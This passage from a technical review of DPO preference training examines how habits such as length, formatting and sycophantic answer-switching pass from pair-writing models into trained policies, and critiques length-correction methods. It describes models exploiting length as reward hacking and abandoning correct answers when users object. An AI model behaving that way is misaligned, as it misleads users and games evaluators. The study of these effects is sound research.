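An overall average can hide the problem. Suppose the first writer uses bullets in 80% of mathematics answers and 30% of casual ones, while the second does the reverse. With equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, each writer uses bullets 55% of the time, and the classifier does no better than chance. But within each domain, bullet use still predicts the label with 75% accuracy. Because the policy sees the prompt, it can learn to add bullets in mathematics and avoid them in conversation. Curci and colleagues prove that the same formula holds within each domain, and they expect this to matter for conventions such as drawing a box around a final answer.

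When a pool of models writes the responses, the formula uses the average gap between the chosen and rejected writers over all pairs. Habits unrelated to quality tend to cancel, because a model with the habit writes the chosen response in some pairs and the rejected one in others. But habits correlated with quality don't cancel, so if stronger models generally write longer answers, even a perfect judge will choose longer answers more often.

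### What single-pair data did to benchmark scores

Curci and colleagues tested this by taking a preference dataset built from many models and a judge, keeping its prompts and replacing the responses. They trained six models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, all released before 2025, with a length-normalized version of DPO. Training on the original data raised each model's average score over seven benchmarks. The replacement pairs, from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, raised it by less for three models and lowered it by up to 3 points for the other three.

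They then tried four more pairs of writers on four of the models. They also built a dataset from nine writers' answers without using a judge. They sorted the writers into three tiers by benchmark score and always marked the higher-tier answer as chosen. The table gives the change in average score in percentage points.

| Trained model | Many writers, with judge | One pair of writers (average of five) | Nine writers, no judge |
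|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B-IT | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

During training, the policies learned to tell chosen from rejected responses much more accurately on single-pair data, by a difference of roughly 27%, but improved less on the benchmarks. This is the pattern we would expect if they had learned a shortcut. Length is an obvious candidate in some cases, since the larger model's answer was longer in 82% of response pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, and in 87% of those from two Gemma models. For two pairs of Olmo 2 models, the larger model's answer was longer less than half the time, yet training on their responses still gave worse results than training on the judged data.

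A classifier used only 11 formatting features of answers to school mathematics problems, such as bold text and numbered lists. Its AUROC, where 50% is chance, was 83% for one of the Olmo 2 pairs and 100% for another pair of writers.

The link from formatting to lower scores is indirect. Curci and colleagues didn't remove the formatting differences and retrain, which they considered impractical on such a varied dataset. The judged data also had a different ranking method, so the number of writers can't explain all of its advantage. The nine-writer dataset is a closer comparison, but it also included writers that the single pairs hadn't used. It was a weak test of diversity too, because the top three writers produced only chosen responses and the bottom three only rejected ones. Anyone who recognized both writers could still have identified the chosen response every time.

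### Sycophancy from pairs that show none

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that a habit can also pass from the models that write the pairs to the policy when hardly any response displays it. They studied sycophantic agreement, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. Their test used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first. The user then pushed back in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model correct itself, and the researchers counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

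The main subject was Olmo 3 7B, whose developers have released its training data and intermediate versions. Its preference data combines 125,000 delta learning pairs, 125,000 pairs built from the responses of a pool of 23 models, which GPT-4.1 judged, and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations.

| Training after the SFT stage | Switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| DPO on all the preference data | 31.6% |
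| DPO on the judged pairs | 21.1% |
| DPO on the delta learning pairs | 38.1% |
| DPO on the delta learning pairs, labels reversed | 0.6% |
| Further SFT on the chosen responses | 21.3% |

(For the fourth row, the paper's text gives 35%.) Reversing the labels nearly eliminated the behavior but also damaged the model, whose accuracy on the full question set fell from 56% to 39%.

The policy gave way far more often than Qwen3-32B, the larger writer, which did so in only 13.6% of cases, so the policy was not simply copying that model. Qwen3-0.6B gave way in 0.6% of cases, so the two writers' rates differed by a factor of more than 22. Under delta learning, the reward that best explains the labels is the log of the ratio between the two writers' probabilities of producing a response. This suggests that how often a policy shows a habit should depend more on the ratio between the writers' rates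 than on either rate alone. Across 15 policies trained on answers from different pairs of Qwen, Llama and Olmo models, the log of the ratio between the writers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the policies' rates.

In the Qwen family, the effect of the ratio is hard to separate from that of size, because the largest model is also the most sycophantic. In Olmo 2, however, the 7-billion-parameter model gave way more often than the 32-billion-parameter one (46.4% against 27.1%). A policy trained to prefer the smaller model's answers gave way in 17.9% of cases, compared with 11.9% for one trained to prefer the larger model's. The difference is small, but its direction matches the models' sycophancy rather than their size.

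Almost nothing in the pairs looks sycophantic. Only 4% of them have more than one turn, and a search of those found 11 in which the user corrected a fact. The model didn't back down in any of the 11. A judge model labeled 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones as agreeing with the user's opinion. When exactly one response in a pair accepted a false premise, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time. A plausible explanation is that the two models' wording differs in many small ways, and the internal changes that make the larger model's wording more likely also make the policy more likely to back down. Blank and colleagues didn't trace those changes.

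Their attempts to filter out the cause failed. One method compares the change in a model's internal activations during DPO with the difference between the two responses in each pair, and removes the pairs that match best. Removing 30,000 pairs this way had previously eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behavior, but removing 60,000 did not reduce sycophancy. A second method selected the 25,000 delta learning pairs that a prompt about yielding to social pressure made most likely. Training on them raised sycophancy by less than 3 points compared with training on a random 25,000, and removing them from the data didn't help. Training on 75,000 random delta learning pairs was enough to reproduce the released DPO model's level of sycophancy. The cause seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset.

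Six other preference losses produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO, including two that use no reference model, SimPO and ORPO. The effect is therefore not specific to the DPO formula. Training on the chosen responses alone had less than half the effect of DPO, so much of the transfer comes from contrasting them with the rejected ones.

Blank and colleagues caution that they trained only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Olmo and Tülu families, and tested sycophancy in a single setting. The results also depend on how the user challenges the model. In an additional test, the user named a specific wrong answer instead of just objecting. The Olmo 3 SFT model gave in 97.5% of the time and the DPO model 96.7%. The lack of an increase could be a ceiling effect, but training on delta learning pairs lowered Tülu 3's rate from 71.4% to 59.7%, even though the same training more than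 doubled its rate on the original challenges. The two Qwen writers also differ little on this test (54.0% for the larger and 59.1% for the smaller), so their ratio gives no reason to expect a rise.

### Whether sycophancy starts earlier

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They tested the released versions of three models at each stage of training and argue that sycophancy is mostly in place before preference training begins. Of their three benchmarks, SycEval measures how often a model gives up a correct mathematical or medical answer after a rebuttal, the Perez test measures how often it sides with a user's stated opinions, and ELEPHANT scores advice for excessive validation and similar faults. Each cell shows the score after SFT and after preference training, in that order.

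| Model | SycEval | Perez | ELEPHANT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 53.4% → 48.0% | 91.8% → 91.8% | 76.6% → 74.2% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 60.5% → 63.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 83.9% → 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 50.9% → 45.1% | 84.8% → 92.0% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised the score in four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. On ELEPHANT, SFT had the largest effect, raising Tülu 3's score, for instance, from 47.5% to 74.5%.

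The two studies disagree less in their measurements than in their conclusions. Yang and colleagues ask how much of a finished model's sycophancy was there before preference training, while Blank and colleagues ask how much the choice of models that write the pairs can change one form of it. Both find that answer-switching rose in Olmo 3 and fell in Tülu 3 during the developers' own DPO stage. The Olmo 3 rise is much smaller on SycEval, probably because its rebuttals escalate to supporting arguments and citations. The SFT model already switches its answer most of the time in response to these, which leaves less room for an increase, but it usually keeps its answer after a bare objection.

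SmolLM 3's developers, like Olmo 3's, paired responses from two Qwen 3 models, but SmolLM 3's sycophancy scores didn't rise on any of the three benchmarks. They used anchored preference optimization, a relative of DPO, and that method did transfer sycophancy in Blank and colleagues' experiments. So a difference in sycophancy between the two writing models on one test doesn't imply that every kind of sycophancy will rise in the model trained on their pairs.

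Yang and colleagues also found a direction in each model's activations that separates sycophantic from non-sycophantic answers, and scored the training examples by how far they lie along it. SFT and preference examples scored about the same on average, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family were also SFT datasets.

This is weak evidence about DPO, which learns from the difference between two responses rather than from their average level. Chosen responses scored higher than rejected ones in all three families. The number of examples is also a poor guide to influence if 75,000 innocuous pairs can more than double a rate that was 12.5% after a much larger SFT stage. The direction itself is doubtful for Olmo 3, because adding it to the model's activations barely made its answers more sycophantic.

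Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that much of the SFT data came from models that had already been through preference training, so some of the apparent effect of SFT may be inherited from that earlier training. Together, the two papers support the modest conclusion that a model can be sycophantic before DPO begins, and that training on pairs written by badly matched models can then make it more so.

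### Correcting for confounders

A statistical correction is one possible remedy when the source of a response biases the labels. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for *confounders*, variables that influence both the material being compared and the judgment. In HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons from Anthropic, the confounder is the annotators' task. Those testing helpfulness wrote ordinary requests and rewarded useful answers, while those testing harmlessness wrote provocative prompts and rewarded safe ones. In SHP, a dataset of Reddit answers, the confounder is the forum, which shapes the question, the answers and the votes.

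The standard remedy, backdoor adjustment, estimates the preference in each context $u$ and averages over contexts according to how common they are overall:

$$P(\text{prefer } y_1 \mid \text{do}(x, y_1, y_2)) = \sum_u P(\text{prefer } y_1 \mid x, y_1, y_2, u)\,P(u).$$

The "do" marks an intervention, so the expression describes what people would prefer if the prompt and responses were set independently of the context. Causal DPO (CDPO) implements this by inserting each of several contexts into the prompt, computing the DPO loss for each, and averaging the losses. HH-RLHF has two contexts, which doubles the computation. For SHP, the researchers sampled 4 of the 18 forums as contexts.

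On three models of up to 3 billion parameters, CDPO ranked held-out pairs more accurately than DPO, by 3 to 6 points on SHP and 1 to 3 points on HH-RLHF. A judge model also compared each policy's answers with the datasets' chosen responses. CDPO had a higher win rate than DPO in five of six cases, by at most 2.2 points. The exception was Qwen2.5-3B on HH-RLHF, where CDPO's win rate was 57.5% and DPO's was 58.2%.

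The algorithm, however, doesn't seem to make the adjustment. Each label comes from one context, but CDPO reuses it with every context it samples. If an annotator preferred a refusal while testing harmlessness, the policy also trains on that pair with the helpfulness task in the prompt and the refusal still marked as chosen. With enough data, this teaches the policy the preferences averaged over whichever contexts produced the pair, which is what ordinary DPO learns. The gains may just come from training on more varied prompts. The held-out pairs are confounded in the same way as the training pairs, so better accuracy on them doesn't show that the bias is gone.

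Even a correct adjustment couldn't separate the effect of which model wrote an answer from the effect of the answer's quality in delta learning data, because the data has no pairs in which the smaller model's answer was preferred.

### Changing who writes the pairs

Using many models to write the pairs helps limit the habits they pass on, as the results for Olmo 3 also suggest. Sycophancy rose much less after DPO on the judged pairs than after DPO on the delta learning pairs. It still rose, perhaps because capable models win more comparisons and are often more sycophantic. Adding more models to the pool would not remove that connection.

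Blank and colleagues recommend choosing models with similar levels of sycophancy to write the pairs, but in their own results the policy's sycophancy still changed when the models were closely matched. Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B had rates of 26.3% and 24.2%, yet preferring the 3B model's answers raised the policy's rate from 12.5% to 21.9%. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B had rates of 6.7% and 5.3%, and preferring the 4B model's answers lowered the policy's rate to 6.6%. Matching also requires the developer to know which habit to measure, and two models with similar sycophancy may still differ in the length or layout of their answers.

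On-policy pairs avoid the mismatch in principle. If the current policy writes both responses, they start out equally likely to contain bullets, sound deferential or run long. Any systematic difference between chosen and rejected responses must then come from the selection, so a biased judge is still a problem. On-policy pairs also require a judge or some other way of checking answers.

The closest evidence comes from Tülu 3, whose developers used a judge and a pool that included on-policy responses. Its sycophancy rate fell from 11.4% to 7.0% during DPO. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the responses with delta learning pairs, the rate rose to 27.0%. The two sets of pairs differed in the judge, the number of writers and the on-policy responses, so the comparison can't show how much the on-policy responses contributed to the lower rate.

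## Why DPO makes answers longer

Papers often merge three common explanations for why models write longer answers after DPO. First, if chosen responses are longer on average, the labels reward length. On-policy pairs still reflect the judge's preferences, and judges often prefer long answers. Second, the DPO loss sums log-ratios over tokens, so long responses can have a larger effect on the margin. Third, the policy may extend a mild preference for length to answers longer than any the annotators compared.

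### How much longer the answers get

Park and colleagues made the first measurements in 2024, with Pythia 2.8B, a small model that is now several generations old. Its answers doubled in length on conversations from HH-RLHF, where chosen responses were on average only 3.9 tokens longer than rejected ones. They also about doubled on Reddit TL;DR, a set of short summaries of Reddit posts, where chosen responses averaged 37.9 tokens and rejected ones 35.2. On both datasets, the lengths of the model's answers went well beyond the normal range of the data. The experiment used three values of β (0.5, 0.1 and 0.05), and smaller values gave longer answers, as expected.

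With β at 0.1 on HH-RLHF, answers became almost twice as long as the SFT model's within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass through the data). The win rate, with GPT-4 as judge, peaked at the same point, and after that only the length and the KL divergence kept rising. Park and colleagues suspect that the policy learned length first, that GPT-4 rated the longer answers higher because it also favors length, and that the policy then failed to learn subtler features of good answers. In a second run, with a length penalty in the loss, answers hardly grew at first and the win rate improved steadily over both epochs, which fits this account.

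Later experiments mostly found smaller increases. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained six models on UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 pairs, with β at 0.1. The table shows average answer length in tokens before and after DPO on two benchmarks of open-ended questions.

| Starting model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, base | 170 → 191 | 220 → 266 |
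| Llama 2 13B, chat | 326 → 368 | 452 → 487 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 156 → 178 | 167 → 235 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 255 → 323 | 326 → 393 |
| Qwen2 7B, base | 160 → 181 | 173 → 204 |
| Qwen2 7B, instruct | 359 → 321 | 373 → 437 |

The base models went through SFT before DPO. Answers became 8% to 41% longer in 11 of the 12 cases. The exception was Qwen2 7B Instruct on MT-Bench, where its answers became 11% shorter, although they became 17% longer on AlpacaEval 2.

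DPO still makes answers longer when trained on newer data. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) used MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowd workers and two experts judged each pair of answers. DPO raised the average length from 289 to 385 tokens in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and from 310 to 378 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The evaluation cut answers off at 512 tokens, so the full increases may be larger.

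### What the gap in the data can explain

A rough calculation suggests that a gap of four tokens, small as it seems, could be enough to double the length of answers.

Suppose that length is the only thing the labels depend on, and that each extra token adds a fixed amount of reward. In the small-margin approximation for logistic regression, this amount is twice the average length difference divided by the average squared length difference. Response lengths in HH-RLHF have a standard deviation of about 74 tokens. If the two lengths in a pair are independent, the average squared difference is about 10,900, and the reward per token is

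$$\frac{2 \times 3.9}{10{,}900} \approx 0.0007.$$

With β at 0.1, the factor of $e^{r/\beta}$ in the optimal policy then rises by 0.7% with each extra token.

This small advantage compounds with each token. The standard deviation of the lengths is close to their mean, as it would be if the model had the same small chance of stopping after every token. For an average of 78 tokens, that chance is 1.3%. Favoring longer responses by 0.7% per token lowers it to 0.57% and raises the average length to about 175 tokens, more than double.

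With β at 0.5, the same calculation gives only 88 tokens. At 0.05 it gives a policy that never stops, so the assumption of a fixed reward per token cannot hold at every length. The lengths in TL;DR cluster more tightly around their mean. For a bell-shaped distribution, the average length grows by roughly the gap divided by β. Here that is 27 tokens, which raises the average from about 37 to 64.

These estimates are crude. If the longer answers in the data were also better, quality would explain part of the gap, and the reward per token would be smaller. If the two answers to a prompt tend to have similar lengths, which seems likely, the reward per token would be larger. Still, the calculation uses only the labels and the objective that DPO shares with RLHF, so the increase in length alone doesn't show that the DPO loss is the cause.

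### What summing over tokens adds

The implicit reward of a response is β times the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. A token's log-ratio is its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. If training raises every log-ratio by 0.05, the sum rises by 10 for a 200-token answer and by 5 for a 100-token answer. With β at 0.1, the implicit rewards are 1.0 for the longer answer and 0.5 for the shorter one. If the longer answer is the chosen one, the margin becomes 0.5 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.474, although the policy has learned nothing about which answer is better. If the shorter answer is the chosen one, the margin becomes −0.5 and the loss rises to 0.974.

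In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue on this basis that DPO overestimates the reward of long chosen responses and underestimates that of short ones. They consider this drawback unique to DPO, because the reward model in RLHF gives the whole response a single score. They add that pairs with overestimated rewards contribute more to the gradient.

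That last claim is only partly right. A longer response does contribute more token terms, but a pair's weight falls as its margin rises. In the example, the pair whose longer answer is chosen has the inflated margin and gets a weight of 0.38, while the pair whose shorter answer is chosen gets 0.62.

More importantly, the token sum doesn't favor length by itself. Raising every log-ratio by 0.05 changes the average margin by

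$$0.05\,\beta \times (\text{average chosen length} - \text{average rejected length}).$$

If chosen and rejected responses have the same average length, pairs with a long chosen response cancel pairs with a long rejected one, so the first training step has no net push to raise all the token log-ratios together. If chosen responses are longer on average, there is such a push, which is mean spurious bias with length as the feature. Later in training, the cancellation may not be exact because the pairs no longer have equal weights. Summing the log-ratios over tokens also doesn't favor longer answers at the exact optimum, where the implicit reward matches the reward behind the labels, up to a constant for each prompt. Two equally good answers to the same prompt then have the same total, spread over more tokens in the longer one.

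The sum makes it very easy for a model to express a preference for length through the token that ends a response. Suppose a model stops with probability 1/100 at each step. Halving that probability doubles the average length. It raises the log-probability of every other token by only 0.005 and lowers that of the end token by 0.69. The log-probability of a 200-token answer therefore rises by 0.31, while that of a 100-token answer falls by 0.19. With β at 0.1, this difference adds just 0.05 to the margin, so the average length can double with hardly any effect on the loss.

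### The argument from gradients

Liu and colleagues offer a more formal argument that the loss favors long chosen responses. Let $p_w$ and $p_l$ be the policy's probabilities for the chosen and the rejected response. Differentiating the loss with respect to each gives

$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial p_w}\right| \Big/ \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial p_l}\right| = \frac{p_l}{p_w},$$

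so the less likely response has the larger derivative. Probability shrinks quickly with length, so a long chosen response will usually be far less likely than a short rejected one. They conclude that DPO then concentrates on making the long chosen response more likely. When the rejected response is the longer one, DPO concentrates on making it less likely, which doesn't necessarily help the short chosen response. On this account, training promotes long chosen responses and neglects short ones.

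The algebra is correct, but training doesn't adjust the probabilities directly. It adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$, and the effect of a parameter change on a probability is proportional to the probability itself:

$$\nabla_\theta\, p = p\,\nabla_\theta \log p.$$

The small probability exactly cancels the large derivative. This leaves the DPO gradient in its usual form, which gives the log-probabilities of both responses the same weight.

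If the chosen response has a log-probability of −200 and the rejected one −100, the derivatives of the DPO loss with respect to their probabilities differ in size by a factor of $e^{100}$, but the derivatives with respect to their log-probabilities are equal in size. The review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states a version of the asymmetry for log-probabilities, which is false for the DPO loss. It separately attributes verbosity to datasets in which the chosen responses are systematically longer, which is a sounder explanation.

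The gradient of a response's log-probability is the sum of its token gradients, so a training step usually changes the log-probability of a longer response more. Doubling a response's length would double the size of its gradient if the token gradients all pointed the same way, and multiply it by about 1.4 if they were unrelated. But this also applies to long rejected responses, whose probability the loss lowers. The loss doesn't determine whether that probability goes to shorter answers or to other long ones.

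An ablation in the same paper also casts doubt on long chosen responses as the main cause. LD-DPO, the remedy Liu and colleagues propose, gives less weight to the tokens in the longer response that extend past the length of the shorter one. After ordinary DPO, answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct averaged 393 tokens on AlpacaEval 2. The average fell to 352 when the reduced weight applied only to chosen responses, 351 when it applied only to rejected ones, and 308 when it applied to both. If the push on long chosen responses were the main cause, reducing the weight only in rejected responses should have shortened answers much less than reducing it only in chosen ones.

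### Whether the preference extends beyond the data

A policy that learns "longer is better" from annotators who preferred a 40-token summary to a 35-token one may apply the rule to a 75-token summary, which those annotators never judged. Park and colleagues looked for such extrapolation by comparing the implicit reward with response length. They found little or no correlation on the responses in the dataset, but length explained 30–46% of the variance in implicit reward on the policy's own answers. They concluded that length exploitation in DPO resembles reward exploitation in RLHF, where the policy finds answers that the reward model overrates because they differ from its training data.

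In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) ran a similar regression on answers from Pythia models trained on TL;DR, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Length explained much more of the variance in the smallest model than in the other two. At every size, it explained more when the policy had stayed closer to the reference model. They hypothesize that a policy relies more on simple features such as length when it has limited capacity or can't move far from the reference model.

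The contrast that Park and colleagues found has a less interesting explanation, though. With a reward of 0.0007 per token, a response in the dataset that is one standard deviation longer than average would gain an advantage of only 0.05. That would be almost undetectable among the other variation in the reward, but by the earlier estimate the same per-token reward is enough to double the length of answers.

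We should expect some correlation between length and implicit reward on the policy's own answers, whatever the policy has learned. The average log-ratio of tokens sampled from the policy is a KL divergence, which can't be negative, so longer answers tend to accumulate more implicit reward. Ferrara and colleagues measured an average of 0.033 per token for their smaller DPO model. Suppose the average is 0.03, the log-ratios vary independently across tokens by the amount typical of such a small divergence, and answers have a mean length of 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 100. Length would then explain about 43% of the variance in implicit reward even if the policy had no preference for longer answers.

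This can't be the whole explanation. If it were, length would explain more of the variance as the policy moves away from the reference model, but Rafailov and colleagues found the opposite. Some extrapolation must also occur on TL;DR, where a summary of twice the average length is nearly three standard deviations above the mean, so the data contain few such summaries from which the policy could learn where to stop. But the 30–46% figure doesn't measure how much extrapolation occurs.

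### Experiments that help separate the causes

MultiPref's annotators favor long responses and Markdown formatting about equally, but DPO made answers longer with little change in how often they used Markdown. Ferrara and colleagues counted a response as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other one. Long responses won by odds of 2.7 to 1, and so did responses with Markdown when the other had none. In the smaller model, DPO made answers 96 tokens longer but raised the share with Markdown only from 58% to 62%, which is within the variation between runs. In the larger model, it added 68 tokens, and the Markdown share barely changed.

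This could mean that the loss gives length special treatment, as the token-sum explanation suggests, but length also had more chances to influence training. The responses differed in length by the required amount in 58.7% of judgments, but differed in Markdown in only 26.4%. The Markdown figures are also corrected for answer length, which removes any increase that comes from writing more. The policy did learn something about formatting. Its implicit reward predicted held-out judgments more accurately when the two responses differed in Markdown than when they didn't, by 6.6 percentage points in the smaller model, compared with 12.6 points for length.

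Another experiment in the same paper shows that DPO can strongly amplify a feature almost unrelated to length. Ferrara and colleagues added signatures to UltraFeedback responses and simulated annotators who favored women's names about as strongly as the MultiPref annotators favored long answers. After DPO, the smaller model's probability of signing with a woman's name rose from 50% to 96%. Women's and men's names had almost the same number of tokens, so the token sum can't explain the increase. However, the signal was unusually clean because about a fifth of the pairs differed only in the signature.

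A more direct test is to remove the difference in token counts. SamPO, which Lu and colleagues propose, does this by sampling the same number of tokens from both responses when it computes the margin. If unequal token counts were the main cause of long answers, SamPO should remove most of the increase in length, but it didn't in the MultiPref experiments. The smaller model's answers averaged 289 tokens before preference training, 385 with DPO and 421 with SamPO. The larger model's answers were almost the same length with SamPO as with DPO.

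Liu and colleagues obtained somewhat better results for SamPO on UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2, its answers were 3 to 38 tokens shorter than DPO's for all six models, which removed 9% to 59% of the length DPO had added. All six models still gave longer answers than before preference training, and on MT-Bench, two gave longer answers with SamPO than with DPO. Unequal token counts may therefore explain part of the growth in some settings, but much of it remains when the counts are equal.

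Lu and colleagues also took two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one with longer chosen responses and one with shorter ones, and used them to show how DPO's implicit rewards depend on length. Length perfectly predicts the label in each set, so the split changes the labels along with the token counts and can't show whether the labels or the token counts are responsible.

Length-balanced data would be more informative. If the longer response won half the time, and chosen and rejected responses had the same average length, the labels would not favor longer responses overall. Any remaining growth in length would need another explanation, such as the loss, extrapolation, or a link between length and another feature annotators liked. Running RLHF on the same pairs at the same KL divergence would then show whether that growth was specific to DPO.

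Repeated training rounds can also make the data more biased. In iterative DPO, the policy writes new responses, a judge or reward model ranks them, and the ranked pairs become the next round's data. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) tested a method that keeps the mix of preferred features stable from round to round. It shortened answers more than either a length penalty on the reward or R-DPO, a length-regularized form of DPO, even though it wasn't designed to control length. This suggests that some of the growth in answer length during iterative training comes from biased selection.

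Results from reward models also show how much the data matters. An explicit reward model gives each response a single score instead of summing log-ratios, yet *One Bias After Another* (2026) found significant length biases in every reward model it tested. An older model based on DeBERTa favored long answers. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, favored short ones and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a longer correct one.

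## Length corrections that keep the reference model

Four variants of DPO are designed to keep answers short without removing the reference model, but none can distinguish padding from useful detail. Length-regularized DPO penalizes the policy for every token it generates. LD-DPO, SamPO and length-normalized DPO change how much each token counts towards the margin. Since DPO learns length mostly from the labels, we should expect a length penalty to have more effect than a change in how the loss counts tokens.

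### A price on every token

Park and colleagues derived length-regularized DPO (R-DPO) from the RLHF objective by subtracting an amount α for each token. The reward $r(x,y)$ still represents what annotators like, including any liking for length, but the policy now maximizes $r(x,y) - \alpha|y|$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The optimal policy has the same form as before:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y) - \alpha|y|)/\beta}.$$

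Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big] + \alpha|y|.$$

The term with $Z(x)$ cancels within a pair, as in ordinary DPO, but the two lengths generally don't. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\text{margin} + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big).$$

The bonus for a long chosen response has the right sign because it accounts for part of the annotator's choice, which leaves less for the policy to learn from that pair.

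Suppose α is 0.01 and the two responses have 200 and 100 tokens. Before the first update, the margin is zero. If the longer response is chosen, the length term is +1 and the pair's gradient weight is $\sigma(-1)$, or 0.27. If the shorter one is chosen, the weight is 0.73. In plain DPO, both weights would be 0.5.

The right α depends on how strongly the labels reward length. The earlier estimate for HH-RLHF was 0.0007 per token, so an α of 0.0007 would cancel that preference. An α of 0.01 is 14 times as large, and with β at 0.1 it would make an answer about 9% less likely for each extra token at the exact optimum. The rough model of stopping that predicted 175 tokens for plain DPO would predict about 10 for R-DPO, compared with 78 in the data.

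This did not happen in Park and colleagues' experiments, where policies trained with α at 0.01 still wrote slightly longer answers than the SFT model. A strong penalty made the implicit reward fall with length on the dataset's responses, but the reward still rose with length on the policy's own answers. The derivation therefore gives the direction of the effect but not its size, so a developer has to find α by trial.

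### What R-DPO gained

Park and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 256 answers from each policy with the dataset's chosen responses. At matched average length, R-DPO improved the win rate by close to 20% on HH-RLHF and close to 15% on TL;DR.

These figures compare R-DPO at a low β with plain DPO at a β of 0.5. A low β lets the policy move further from the reference model, which in plain DPO also makes its answers much longer. With the penalty, length stayed down while the KL divergence rose. The comparison is fair for a developer with a fixed length budget, but doesn't show that the penalty improves answers at a given β. At the same β, the win rate rose slightly on HH-RLHF and fell slightly on TL;DR, and Park and colleagues describe neither change as statistically significant.

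Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, read the TL;DR results less favorably. With β at 0.05, they put the win rate at about 56% without a penalty and about 45% and 44% with the two penalties tested. For samples of 256, an 11-point drop is about 2.5 standard errors, so it probably isn't noise from sampling the answers. GPT-4's bias toward long answers may explain some of the drop, and each setting had only one training run. Lamparth and colleagues also cite a later test on Llama 2 70B, in which R-DPO shortened answers but left the length-controlled win rate unchanged or lower.

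The settings in the original paper are unclear. For HH-RLHF, α is 0.01 in the comparison of lengths, 0.005 or 0.01 in the comparison of win rates, and 0.1 in a two-epoch training run. For TL;DR, α is 0.05 in the comparison of lengths and 0.2 or 0.5 in the comparison of win rates. With α at 0.5, a pair whose chosen summary was 15 tokens longer would start with a weight of 0.0006 and have almost no effect on training. It seems more likely that the decimal points in 0.2 and 0.5 are misplaced, since 0.02 and 0.05 would fit the value used in the comparison of lengths. The results also mention a β of 0.01, which is not on the list of tested values and is probably meant to be 0.1.

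The two-epoch run is the best evidence for R-DPO, because R-DPO and plain DPO used the same β of 0.1. At the end of the run, R-DPO had a higher win rate than plain DPO, with less than 40% of the KL divergence and almost half the answer length. However, this evidence comes from a single run of one 2.8-billion-parameter model.

### Discounting the surplus tokens

In LD-DPO, Liu and colleagues discount the longer response's surplus tokens with an exponent. If the shorter response has $m$ tokens, the longer one's modified probability is

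$$\hat\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t \le m} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \prod_{t > m} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{a}.$$

The exponent $a$, which Liu and colleagues call α, lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the α in R-DPO. Raising a probability to the power $a$ multiplies its logarithm by $a$. At $a = 1$ the method is plain DPO, and at $a = 0$ it ignores everything after token $m$.

The justification for this is rather thin. Liu and colleagues write each surplus token's probability $p$ as $p^{a} \cdot p^{1-a}$, call the second factor the "verbosity preference" and drop it. But both factors are powers of the same number, so factoring $p$ this way doesn't separate the preference for length from the preference for content. The method just gives less weight to whatever comes late in the longer response.

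LD-DPO nevertheless worked well on the six Llama and Qwen models, all released in 2023 or 2024, that Liu and colleagues used in their DPO experiments. Its answers were 10–40% shorter than DPO's. They report that it consistently beat DPO, R-DPO, SamPO and two other methods on MT-Bench's average score and AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. It also improved scores on reasoning benchmarks. The more capable models were less sensitive to length during DPO, so a value of $a$ that suits one model may not suit another.

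The comparison with R-DPO may be somewhat uneven. Liu and colleagues tried ten values of $a$, from 0.1 to 1.0, but list only one α for R-DPO, 0.05. With that α, the R-DPO formula gives a pair whose responses differ by 100 tokens a starting weight of 0.007 if the longer response is chosen and 0.993 if the shorter one is. R-DPO might have performed better with a smaller penalty.

### Equalizing the token counts

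SamPO sums the log-ratios of every token in the shorter response and of an equal number of randomly sampled tokens from the longer one. Its full name refers to "down-sampled KL divergence" because these log-ratios are the terms of a KL divergence. SamPO adds no new hyperparameters.

Length-normalized DPO uses averages instead of samples, dividing each response's implicit reward $\hat{r}$ by its number of tokens:

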